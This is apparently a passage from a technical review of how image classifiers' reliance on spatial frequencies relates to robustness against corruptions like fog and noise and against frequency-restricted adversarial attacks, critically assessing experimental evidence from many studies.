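Used alone, a curriculum that starts with low frequencies improved accuracy in fog and at low contrast but reduced it on all four kinds of noise. Training with a low-pass filter has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues think the network adapts to fine detail late in training and comes to depend on it. They call the result a high-frequency bias in their text but a low-frequency bias in a table caption, so the accuracies are a better guide than the names. Clean accuracy barely changed, so the results on noise are absolute losses, of between one and three points. The table doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

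The results for noisy patches alone contrast most sharply with Yin and colleagues' results. In a separate comparison without the curriculum, the patches raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%. Accuracy also rose from 38.4% to 40.2% in fog and from 45.8% to 47.8% at low contrast, but fell from 37.2% to 35.4% on Gaussian blur. The gain was much smaller in fog than on noise, but there was no sign of the large loss in fog that followed Gaussian augmentation of whole images. Zhang and colleagues credit the clean area around each patch, which lets the network keep learning from undisturbed detail. Their experiment also differs from Yin and colleagues' in its architecture and its use of unlabelled images, so it cannot isolate the effect of the patches.

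With both methods together, accuracy was 25 points higher than DINOv2's on Gaussian noise and about one point higher in fog. Of the 19 corruptions, accuracy fell only on zoom blur, elastic stretching and pixelation, by at most 2.6 points. A heat map again showed higher error than DINOv2's at middle-to-high frequencies, a weakness that most of the corruption scores did not show.

The gain did not carry over to a larger experiment. With a bigger network and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average error on corrupted images was 56.7% for the new method and 56.5% for DINOv2, and the new method's accuracy on clean images was 1.6 points lower. Zhang and colleagues present this as equal robustness with less training compute.

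### When low frequencies are a shortcut

The undefended network in Yin and colleagues' experiments coped well with fog, but Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that this depends on the images. They trained networks to recognise types of tissue in microscope scans, fabrics, ground surfaces and computer-generated pictures. The useful evidence in these tasks is mostly fine texture, but the networks based most of their decisions on the few lowest frequencies, which carry shading and other effects of the background or camera. Even the lightest level of fog cut accuracy by as much as 70%.

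Şirin and colleagues then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images. They used the discrete cosine transform, whose terms form a grid with the lowest frequency in one corner, and deleted one diagonal at a time, starting from that corner. This improved accuracy by up to 10% on clean images and up to 40% in fog. The gain on clean images means the networks had been relying on poor evidence even when the images were uncorrupted.

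The first diagonal contains only the average level of each colour channel. On the ground-surface images, a ResNet-50 averaged 69.0% over six training settings with complete images and 76.0% with only these channel levels removed. Removing four diagonals gave the best average, 76.8%. Most of the improvement on clean images therefore came from removing overall brightness and colour rather than the rest of the low band.

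Part of the gain in fog comes from filtering. Şirin and colleagues removed low frequencies after adding the fog, so much of the fog was gone before the images reached the network. The remaining fog still reduced accuracy, because fog also has a weaker high-frequency part and the retrained network depended more on high frequencies. Its best accuracy in fog stayed well below its best accuracy on clean images.

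Gaussian blur had little effect on networks trained on complete images, because they made little use of the detail that blur removes. Training with the low frequencies deleted raised accuracy on blurred images in some cases and lowered it in others. The new features suited the tasks better, but blur removed them more easily. Compared with ordinary training, the method therefore gave an uneven gain where accuracy on blurred images held up and an absolute loss where it fell.

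On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, removing low frequencies improved clean accuracy by only 0.6%, little more than the variation between training runs. Light fog barely affected the ordinary network, as Yin and colleagues also found, and in heavier fog removing low frequencies noticeably reduced accuracy. Among large pretrained networks tested on the ground-surface images, removing low frequencies raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5% on clean images and 4% on corrupted ones, but sharply reduced the accuracy of CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. A filter that improves one network's accuracy in fog can therefore reduce another's, depending on which frequencies are useful for the task.

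### Fine-tuning on blur or on noise

A defence against one corruption can also leave robustness to the other unchanged. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. Each copy was trained on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three strengths. Despite the paper's title, this is ordinary augmentation with fixed corruptions and involves no adversarial attack.

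Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, and training on noise similarly helped with new noisy images. The blur-trained networks' accuracy on strong noise changed little or not at all, and the same was true of the noise-trained networks on strong blur. Accuracy on clean images also stayed about the same, so neither kind of training caused a measurable loss.

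Gao and colleagues call blur the low-frequency corruption and noise the high-frequency one, probably because a blurred image contains mostly low frequencies. Yin and colleagues classify corruptions by the change they make to the image, and by that definition both are high-frequency. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether training on noise harms accuracy in fog. It shows that two corruptions can both damage fine detail and still require separate training, which a theory based on frequency alone would not predict.

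The tests used 1,000 images, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A loss as large as the one Gaussian augmentation caused in fog would have been obvious, but a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed.

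## Attacks confined to one frequency band

Fog and grain are not aimed at any particular classifier, so testing a network on them does not measure how well it resists an attacker who searches a frequency band for perturbations that fool it. Adversarial training makes unrestricted attacks less successful. The network may have become harder to fool at every frequency, or only at the frequencies the training attacks used. In the second case, an attacker could switch to another band.

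### The spectrum of attacks before and after adversarial training

Yin and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 test image with PGD and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that caused an error. Against the normally trained network, the perturbations had about the same strength at all frequencies, so a larger share of their strength was at high frequencies than in photographs. Against the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, similar to photographs.

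A gradient-based attack follows the network's input gradient, so the attack and the gradient should have similar spectra. Krishnamachari and colleagues plotted the two spectra together and found a close match, which varied with the dataset, architecture and training method. When they trained networks with a penalty that pushed the gradient towards middle frequencies, the attacks moved there too.

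This match explains the shift that Yin and colleagues saw, but it does not show whether the low band became more vulnerable. Suppose the gradient of an ordinary network has length 3 in the low band and 9 in the high band, so 10% of its power is low-frequency. If adversarial training reduces these lengths to 2 and 1, the low share rises to 80%, although a small low-frequency attack does a third less damage. Lengths of 4 and 2 would also give a low share of 80%, but the same attack would do a third more damage than before training. Only an attack confined to the low band can distinguish these cases.

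Published descriptions of these spectra also disagree. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, report that clean and adversarial images differ mainly at low frequencies, while Chen and colleagues report differences mainly at high ones. Part of the disagreement may arise because Chen and colleagues divide the amplitude of the adversarial image by that of the clean image at each frequency, which makes even a perturbation with a flat spectrum look high-frequency.

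### Why removing high frequencies is not a defence

Several groups of researchers proposed JPEG compression as a simple way to filter out the high-frequency energy in attacks on ordinary networks, because it discards much of an image's fine detail. Yin and colleagues expected any such method to fail, because their ordinary network had high error at nearly every frequency.

An attacker who knows about a filter can attack it and the network behind it as a single network, though the filter may well spoil a perturbation computed without it. The gradient of the combined network contains only frequencies that the filter lets through, so the attack automatically avoids the ones it removes. PGD's success against the ResNet-18 that Huang, Lin and colleagues trained on low-passed images showed that relying on low frequencies gives no protection either.

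In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger measured how much restricting an attack to low frequencies weakens it. Using only the lowest-frequency terms of the discrete cosine transform, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would change the label an ordinary ResNet-50 gave to an ImageNet image. The last column of the table converts their mean squared errors into root-mean-square changes per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

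| Share of frequency terms available | Highest frequency, cycles per image | Success rate | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 112 | 100% | 1.3 steps |
| 1/64 | about 14 | 100% | 2.1 steps |
| 1/256 | about 7 | 95.5% | 3.2 steps |
| 1/1,024 | about 3.5 | 56.0% | 3.2 steps |

Restricted to 1/64 of the terms, all low-frequency, the attack still succeeded on every image, with perturbations only about 1.6 times as long as those of the unrestricted attack. Under the square-root rule, an attack restricted to the same number of random directions would need perturbations about eight times as long. For this network, harmful directions were therefore unusually concentrated in the low frequencies.

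Guo and colleagues also tested two defences that transform the image before it reaches the network: JPEG compression and reducing each colour channel to three bits, or eight levels. The attacker saw only whether the predicted label was still correct, and had to shrink a large perturbation step by step while keeping the label wrong. An unrestricted search made no progress against either defence. A low-frequency search reduced the average change to about eight brightness steps after 30,000 queries, without using any knowledge of the transformation.

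The defences did slow the attack. Against the undefended network, the low-frequency search needed only about 2,900 queries on average, and the perturbations it found were little more than half as large.

### Low-frequency attacks on the 2017 defences

Guo and colleagues' networks had no adversarial training. Sharma and colleagues tested defences that included it, taking the top four from a competition between attacks and defences at NeurIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. Each defence placed a preprocessing step in front of a group of ImageNet networks, and all four groups included the same adversarially trained network. Sharma and colleagues attacked that network alone and then behind each preprocessing step: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations, and median smoothing. For comparison, they used the undefended network NasNetLarge.

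Sharma and colleagues ran the competition's winning attack, a version of PGD with momentum, on 1,000 images with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255. They ran it first without a mask and then with their low-, middle- and high-frequency masks and their random mask. In a harder version with a limit of 32/255, the attacker had to produce a specific wrong label.

The low-frequency mask did better than the other three throughout. All four masks shrank the search space equally, so the low-frequency mask succeeded because of the frequencies it kept.

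Whether the low-frequency attack also beat the unrestricted one depended on the defence:

- Against the undefended network, the low-frequency attack was weaker than the unrestricted one.
- Against the adversarially trained network alone, it was stronger when the attacker had only one step or needed a particular wrong label. It was slightly weaker in the ordinary ten-step attack, because the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently.
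- Against the same network behind a preprocessing step, it was much stronger. The competition's winning defence, the denoiser, gave no protection at all beyond that of the network behind it.

Sharma and colleagues also computed perturbations on one network and tried them on another. Unrestricted perturbations were much less successful against defended networks than against the undefended one. The difference was smaller for low-frequency perturbations, and it nearly disappeared when those perturbations had been computed on adversarially trained networks. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as the undefended one.

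The defences improved robustness to unrestricted attacks but left robustness to low-frequency attacks about the same, and nothing in the results suggests that they reduced it. However, NasNetLarge has a different architecture from the defended network, so some of their similarity at low frequencies, or their difference elsewhere, could come from the architecture rather than the defences.

The low band was also wide. The comparison between defended and undefended networks used a mask of 128 by 128 terms on images 299 pixels across, which reaches about 64 cycles per image. A full cycle at that frequency spans fewer than five pixels, so the "low-frequency" attack could alter fairly fine texture.

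The changes were visible at a limit of 16/255, although people could still recognise the objects. The adversarially trained network was also weak by later standards, as the success of the ordinary, unrestricted ten-step attack shows. Its results therefore give little indication of how a better defence would perform in the low band.

### The missing effect on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and found that restricting the attack to low frequencies made it less effective. The table gives the success rate of a ten-step attack with full knowledge of the network and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

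| Frequency terms kept | Highest frequency, cycles per image | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (all) | 16 | 54.6% |
| 576 | 12 | 48.1% |
| 256 | 8 | 46.4% |
| 64 | 4 | 37.0% |
| 16 | 2 | 26.5% |

These figures evidently include the 12.9% of clean images that the network mislabels, because the first figure is close to the error that Mądry and colleagues measured under attack. The unrestricted attack therefore added 41.7 points of error. The attack added 33.5 points, or 80% as much, when limited to the lowest quarter of the terms, and about a third as much as the unrestricted attack when limited to 16 terms.

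The CIFAR-10 network was therefore still quite vulnerable to low-frequency attacks, but these attacks had no advantage over unrestricted ones, unlike on ImageNet. The experiment included no high-frequency mask and no undefended network, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the network more or less vulnerable at low frequencies.

Sharma and colleagues think that CIFAR-10 images are simply too small to contain a varied range of frequencies.

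### Dependence on the dataset

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue instead that the vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset. They attacked one of 64 frequencies at a time and compared ResNet-18 networks with and without adversarial training. They set the $\ell_\infty$ limit to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet.

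On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful than low-frequency ones against the ordinary network but less successful against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training left the ranking of frequencies by attack success much the same and improved accuracy under attack across the whole spectrum. Adversarial training also moved the gradients from high to low frequencies on CIFAR-10, while on the other two datasets they were already in the low-to-middle range and became more concentrated there.

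For ImageNet, this is evidence that adversarial training gives the low band some protection. The comparison is also cleaner than Sharma and colleagues' because the networks share an architecture. On CIFAR-10, the low band could have become the weaker one simply because the high band improved more, so the reversal does not establish that robustness in the low band fell.

The two ImageNet studies may be compatible, since Sharma and colleagues allowed changes four times as large and let the attack combine thousands of frequencies. If a network is equally sensitive to $m$ waves, a small attack that combines them all has $\sqrt m$ times the effect of a single wave with the same $\ell_2$ norm. A network could therefore resist a perturbation at any single frequency and still fail when an attack uses the whole low band.

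Maiya and colleagues note that their $\ell_\infty$ attacks also extend outside the intended frequency band, because the attacks use the sign of the filtered gradient. They found similar gradient patterns for $\ell_2$ attacks, which stay within the band.

To test whether image size explains the difference between datasets, Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images and trained new networks on them. The gradients behaved much as before, which counts against Sharma and colleagues' explanation.

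Another experiment suggests that the content of the images matters. Maiya and colleagues deleted 90% of the terms in the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, then tested the networks on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little effect except on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the larger images seem to depend more on low frequencies, which are also where attacks on them are most effective.

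Huang, Lin and colleagues found the same difference when they filtered finished perturbations. On Tiny ImageNet, the low-frequency part caused most of the harm, while on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both parts were harmful.

There is less agreement about ordinary ImageNet networks. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that these networks' gradients peak at medium and high frequencies, and they use this to explain why Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency attack was relatively weak against an undefended network. Maiya and colleagues place the gradients in the low-to-middle range. Part of the difference may arise because Krishnamachari and colleagues sum the power in each ring of frequencies, which moves the peak of their curve towards high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* finds middle frequencies more prominent in attacks on an ordinary vision transformer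 than in attacks on an adversarially trained one, but this comparison does not show where either spectrum peaks.

### Training against low-frequency attacks

Sharma and colleagues left open whether low-frequency attacks are inherently hard to resist or just rare in adversarial training. In experiments that bear on this question, Maiya and colleagues next divided the frequencies into four bands and trained a network on attacks confined to each one. They then repeated this with 64 single frequencies per dataset.

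On all three datasets, the networks did well against attacks at the frequencies they had trained on, including the low ones. This favours the second explanation, at least for attacks within these limits. Networks trained on middle or high frequencies withstood attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, but those trained on low frequencies were robust over a narrower range.

This result is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that training on fog noise made a network perform worse in fog, because that network also became less sensitive to single low-frequency waves, and Maiya and colleagues did not test their own networks in fog. They nevertheless present the two results as a disagreement.

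In a further experiment, they computed a low-frequency and a high-frequency attack for each training image and added the two with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, giving more weight to the low-frequency attack generally made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, robustness then fell steeply at $\lambda=0.9$, and on CIFAR-10 it also rose at first and then fell steeply. Training almost entirely on low-frequency attacks was therefore a poor choice for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet networks are most vulnerable at low-to-middle frequencies.

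### Filtering finished adversarial examples

The frequencies to which a model is vulnerable may also depend on its architecture. To compare convolutional networks with vision transformers, Chen and colleagues attacked each without restricting the frequency, then low-pass filtered the whole adversarial image and measured accuracy at different filter cutoffs.

For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same on adversarial and clean images when the filter was very narrow. As the filter widened, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to a peak of around 40%, because more of the object became visible. It then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation came through. For the transformers, accuracy was already 10 to 20 points lower on adversarial images than on clean ones when the filter passed only low frequencies. The difference between the architectures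 also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with four attack methods.

Chen and colleagues infer that filtering out middle and high frequencies can "effectively alleviate the vulnerability" of convolutional networks. Their experiment doesn't support this, because the attacker did not know about the filter. Low-frequency attacks fooled Guo and colleagues' ResNet-50, which is also a convolutional network, on every image. The results for transformers have the same limitation. They show which frequencies do the damage in an unrestricted attack, but not whether transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks to an attack confined to low frequencies.

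Attacks confined to low frequencies from the start can succeed about as often as those confined to high frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for low-frequency attacks and 82% for high-frequency attacks on vision-language models, which take both images and text.

Filtering also damages the image itself, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test in which they swapped frequency bands between each clean image and its adversarial version, leaving every image with a complete spectrum. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial image did most of the harm on an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies did most of it on an adversarially trained one. This agrees with the shift in Yin and colleagues' spectra and also shows that the low-frequency part of the perturbation is what fools the adversarially trained network.

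### Structured attacks on newer defences

In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) tested more recent defended networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Their attack builds its perturbation from Gabor functions, which are short bursts of waves, each with its own position, frequency and direction. The attack can therefore place a pattern of a chosen frequency in one part of the image.

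They compared this attack with AutoAttack, a standard collection of $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and with a version of PGD that works on Fourier terms. The table gives the average success rate on ImageNet for perturbations computed on one network and tested on another from the same group. The limit for the two comparison attacks was 4/255.

| Group of networks | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Fourier attack |
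|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| Defended | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |

The Gabor attack succeeded about twice as often as the other two attacks against defended networks that were not used to compute it. When the attacker had full access to the network, the Gabor attack succeeded at almost the same rate as AutoAttack.

These figures are hard to compare because the attacks had different limits. The changes permitted by the Gabor attack form an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, which Kouni and colleagues sized to have the same volume as the $\ell_\infty$ set. Sets of equal volume can still permit perturbations of different sizes. In two dimensions, an ellipse with half-axes of 4 and 1/4 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but it permits changes four times as large in one direction. An image has many thousands of dimensions, which allow far more such stretching.

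Doubling the limit raised AutoAttack's success rate on defended networks from 30.9% to 41.6%, but the Gabor attack's only from 63.4% to 63.5%. The Gabor attack's original limit may therefore have been higher than it needed. However, Kouni and colleagues' example images score higher on a standard measure of visual similarity after the Gabor attack than after the other two, so the high limit did not make those perturbations more conspicuous by that measure.

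The experiment shows that networks with modern defences can still be vulnerable to kinds of perturbation they were not trained on. It does not test whether Sharma and colleagues' result holds for these networks, because the Gabor attack can combine low and high frequencies. In a more direct test, with Maiya and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, adversarial training reduced vulnerability at low frequencies as well as high ones.

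## Whether frequency reliance causes robustness

Many frequency-based defences assume that a network's reliance on certain frequency bands causes its robustness, so changing that reliance will change its robustness. Yin and colleagues make the same kind of causal claim when they attribute the losses in fog to a greater reliance on low frequencies.

Much of the evidence that frequency reliance causes robustness is correlational. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer to those preferred in monkey V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than other networks do. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, proposed that networks trained to resemble the brain are robust partly because they inherit its preference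 for low frequencies. But robustness could also produce the preference, or the training could produce both separately.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing a network's frequency reliance in some other way and measuring whether its robustness also changes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) cites an example involving shape bias, the tendency to label an object by its shape rather than its texture. Shape bias and robustness often occur together, but one augmentation method raised shape bias without making networks more robust to common corruptions.

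### The human channel

People recognise objects using a narrow range of frequencies. When Subramanian and colleagues added noise to one octave at a time, human accuracy fell most when the noise was at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. On a 224-pixel image, each of these cycles spans four to eight pixels. Later work calls this band the human channel. It is one octave wide, close to the width earlier studies found for recognising letters and detecting striped patterns.

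The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves wide in ViT-B, a vision transformer, to 6 octaves wide in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was sensitive to noise across most of the seven octaves tested.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Their shape-bias results fit this idea, since networks with narrower channels relied more on shape. But stronger adversarial training made a ResNet-50 more robust and also widened its channel. Shao and colleagues cite the study as linking robustness to concentration on the human channel, but among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones were less concentrated.

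The channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 66% of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained networks. These were ten versions of one architecture, each trained at a different adversarial strength, including zero. Among ten networks, three properties unrelated to robustness would explain about a third of the variation by chance. The strength of training also explains the trends in both the channel and robustness without any causal link between the two. Subramanian and colleagues leave the question of causation to later experiments.

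### Networks aligned to the visual cortex

Shao and colleagues tested the causal claim with neural guidance, which trains a network to classify images while making its second-to-last layer resemble brain activity recorded in scans of people viewing pictures. They trained seven networks, each using activity from a different region of the visual cortex, from V1 up to TO. Networks guided by later regions were generally more robust to PGD attacks. Guidance from random signals, or from brain responses to the wrong images, gave no such benefit.

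To see whether frequency could explain the gains, Shao and colleagues attacked each network and measured the share of the successful perturbations' energy in each octave. For each octave, they ranked the networks once by the change in this share relative to an unguided network and once by the gain in robustness. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

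| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

These correlations are strong, but they come from only ten networks, seven guided and three controls. The result for 7 to 14 cycles would not remain statistically significant after correcting for tests on six bands, although the other three would. The bands are also not independent, because their shares must add up to 100%, so a fall at the highest frequencies has to raise the share in at least one other band.

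Attack spectra do not measure reliance directly, so the correlations show only that guidance changed how attack energy was distributed across frequencies, and that this change correlated with robustness.

### Steering networks towards a band

Shao and colleagues also intervened on frequency reliance, using phase scrambling to steer networks towards chosen frequency bands. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet categories without any brain data, five for each condition. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept the phases in the target band and scrambled the rest. They then tested the networks on unscrambled images under PGD attacks with $\ell_\infty$ limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

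The lowest band, below 3.5 cycles per image, contains only 18 waves in each colour channel, so Shao and colleagues also tried wider low-frequency masks based on Gaussian blur. One mask, from a blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, has a value of about 0.5 at 28 cycles per image and 0.06 at 56, so it partly preserves the human channel. Earlier studies used such blurs to favour low frequencies, but their gains might have come from the human channel instead.

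| Content left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, tapering off as in a Gaussian blur | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
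| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower by a larger amount |

Shao and colleagues steered networks towards the band with the nearly perfect correlation, but this gave no benefit. The steering did work, since attacks on these networks had more of their energy in the human channel. Read literally, the formula for the mask centres it at 22.6 cycles per image, which is below the channel. Subramanian and colleagues count octaves from 1.75 cycles, which puts the centre at 39.6 cycles per image, and the shift in the attack spectra suggests that Shao and colleagues did the same.

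It is less clear that using the human channel caused the harm. Robustness fell in every condition that scrambled the lowest frequencies, including the one that scrambled nothing else. The network steered towards the human channel may therefore have become less robust because it trained on images with scrambled low frequencies. Alternating between the two bands does not solve this problem, since each altered image kept only one of them. Keeping both bands intact in the same image would better test whether they work together.

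The low-frequency gains were too small to explain the effect of neural guidance. For a closer comparison, Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks the same way as the guided ones, starting from pretrained weights.

- One set kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles in 80% of the training images. The shift in attack energy was about twice as large as in the guided networks, but these networks were no more robust than any of the seven.
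- Another set used a mixture of blur-based masks. The shift was up to four times as large, but robustness only matched that of the network guided by LO, a middle region whose guidance had barely changed the low-frequency share.

If the low-frequency share were the main cause, a much larger shift should have given at least as much robustness. This assumes that the benefit keeps growing with the shift, but it might peak early and then decline, as it did when Maiya and colleagues trained almost entirely on low-frequency attacks. An early peak would not explain how guidance by LO improved robustness with hardly any shift, though.

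Shao and colleagues also tried removing the unwanted bands instead of scrambling them. This did not improve robustness, even for low frequencies, and the attack spectra moved less precisely. A network trained on filtered images never learns that content in the missing bands can be misleading.

Huang and colleagues made a more extreme intervention by training a network only on low-passed images. The table compares this network with their adversarially trained one.

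| Test on CIFAR-10 | Trained on low-passed images | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Complete images | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| Low-passed at width 16 | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Low-passed at width 8 | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| PGD attack | 0.05% | 51.7% |

Both networks kept most of their accuracy without the higher frequencies, but only the adversarially trained one withstood the attack. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the low-pass network scored 0.0% under attack and the adversarially trained network scored 27.8% and 23.3%. The adversarially trained network made better use of the coarsest content, which might contribute to its robustness, but relying on low frequencies was not enough to make a network robust.

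### Penalties on the gradient's spectrum

Another way to intervene is to leave the images alone and change the network's input gradient. Chan and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

$$L=L_{cls}-\lambda\log B_{low}$$

where $L_{cls}$ is the usual classification loss and $B_{low}$ is their score for how far the gradient favours low frequencies. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gradient towards low frequencies and a negative one towards high frequencies. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Some of the adversarial training used the full PGD attack, and some used a cheaper attack with a single step.

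| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 48.7% | 0% |
| Ordinary, pushed low | 93.1% | 86.6% | 73.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| One-step adversarial | 84.8% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 69.4% | 0.01% |
| One-step, pushed low | 79.9% | 56.6% | 42.0% | 76.6% | 46.3% |
| One-step, pushed high | 83.2% | 67.2% | 50.9% | 62.9% | not given |
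| PGD adversarial | 79.3% | 56.4% | 41.2% | 75.2% | 49.6% |

With ordinary training, pushing the gradient towards low frequencies raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 5.6 points and left fog accuracy about the same. Accuracy at low contrast fell by 1.7 points, which is not much more than the variation between runs. These results are closer to an uneven gain than to the trade-off between low and high frequencies that Chan and colleagues describe. They note that their penalty, unlike adversarial training, did not concentrate the gradient on the very lowest frequencies, and that a stronger penalty did but gave worse results overall.

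Pushing the one-step networks toward low frequencies improved their accuracy under noise and reduced it in fog, while pushing them toward high frequencies did the reverse. But most of the 6.4-point loss in fog matches a 4.9-point loss on clean images, and several of these accuracies varied by four to seven points between runs.

On CIFAR-100, a network trained with a penalty that pushed it toward low frequencies was more accurate than an ordinary network by 3.4 points in fog, 2.9 at low contrast and 0.9 on Gaussian noise. The frequency account predicts a larger gain on Gaussian noise than on fog or low contrast. Chan and colleagues also used a lower maximum learning rate for the penalized network, so the penalty may not be responsible for all of the difference.

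Adding this penalty to one-step adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 46.3%, and the networks also withstood 43.2% of AutoAttack's perturbations. But without adversarial training, the penalty achieved nothing against PGD. It may have helped mainly by preventing a failure of one-step training, which on its own left the network with 85.1% accuracy under the one-step attack and almost none under PGD. GradAlign, which instead keeps the gradient pointing in a similar direction at nearby images, worked about as well, at 47.0%. The penalised network also had a higher maximum learning rate than the one-step network without the penalty.

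Changing the gradient's spectrum may not stop an attack, because the share of power in each band does not depend on the gradient's length. If a penalty moves all the power to low frequencies without shortening the gradient, a small unrestricted attack is as harmful as before, and a small attack confined to low frequencies is more harmful than before.

### Similar gradient spectra, different results in fog

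Krishnamachari and colleagues penalise the share of the gradient's power outside a chosen third of the frequency range. Another version of their penalty spreads the power evenly over all frequencies. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on moderate corruptions. On these 224-pixel images, their low band reaches about 37 cycles per image, so it includes part of the human channel.

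| Training | Penalty weight | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 84.6% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Pushed low | 0.5 | 84.4% | 63.4% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Pushed low | 1 | 83.8% | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Pushed high | 0.5 | 87.3% | 60.4% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Pushed high | 1 | 86.9% | 56.3% | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| Spread evenly | 0.5 | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
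| Spread evenly | 1 | 85.5% | 62.3% | 40.5% | 42.4% |
| Gaussian augmentation | none | 84.8% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training | none | 81.8% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

Adversarial training and the low-frequency penalty both concentrated the gradient at low frequencies. Adversarial training cut accuracy in fog by 31 points, while the penalty changed it by at most about two points. A low-frequency gradient alone therefore does not make a network fail in fog. The two networks' gradients could still differ within the low band, and a gradient concentrated at one or two cycles per image would matter more in fog than one concentrated at 30.

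The effect of the other penalties on accuracy in fog depended heavily on their weight. The penalty that spreads the gradient evenly raised accuracy by 15 points at a weight of 0.5 and lowered it by four at a weight of 1. Krishnamachari and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that raising the weight of the low-frequency penalty from 0.5 to 1 reduced clean accuracy without changing the gradient's spectrum. If the same holds on ImageNet, networks with nearly identical spectra can differ by 19 points in fog.

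Their tests on filtered images also count against the claim that noise training harms fog accuracy by increasing reliance on low frequencies. On ImageNet images low-passed at a radius of 20 cycles, the ordinary network scored 54.2%, the adversarially trained one 54.3% and the one with Gaussian augmentation 36.7%. Both defences made the network worse in fog without making it better at using low-frequency content alone. On CIFAR-10 images low-passed at a radius of 5, however, adversarial training raised accuracy from 18.6% to 67.5%, while Gaussian augmentation raised it only to 19.5%.

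Gaussian augmentation may have had too little effect in this experiment, because the noise level was 0.1, while Yin and colleagues used up to 0.4 on ImageNet. The augmentation still lowered accuracy in fog by almost ten points. These results suggest that a network can become more sensitive to low-frequency changes without relying more on the low-frequency content of images, and that this sensitivity is what lowers accuracy in fog.

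Attacks on the penalised networks followed the gradient's spectrum, but Krishnamachari and colleagues do not report how often those attacks succeeded, and their corruption table leaves out noise. Their experiments therefore show that the gradient's spectrum influences which frequencies an attack perturbs, but not whether it influences how hard the attack is to resist.

### Partial cause, by-product or incomplete description

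The interventions don't rule out reliance on low frequencies as a partial cause of robustness. Shao and colleagues' low-frequency networks sometimes gained a little robustness, and scrambling only the lowest frequencies reduced it. Shao and colleagues also report that Li and colleagues improved robustness by placing a fixed low-pass filter in front of a network. But such a filter changes the gradients used in both training and the attack, so the gain may not come from the network's preference for low frequencies.

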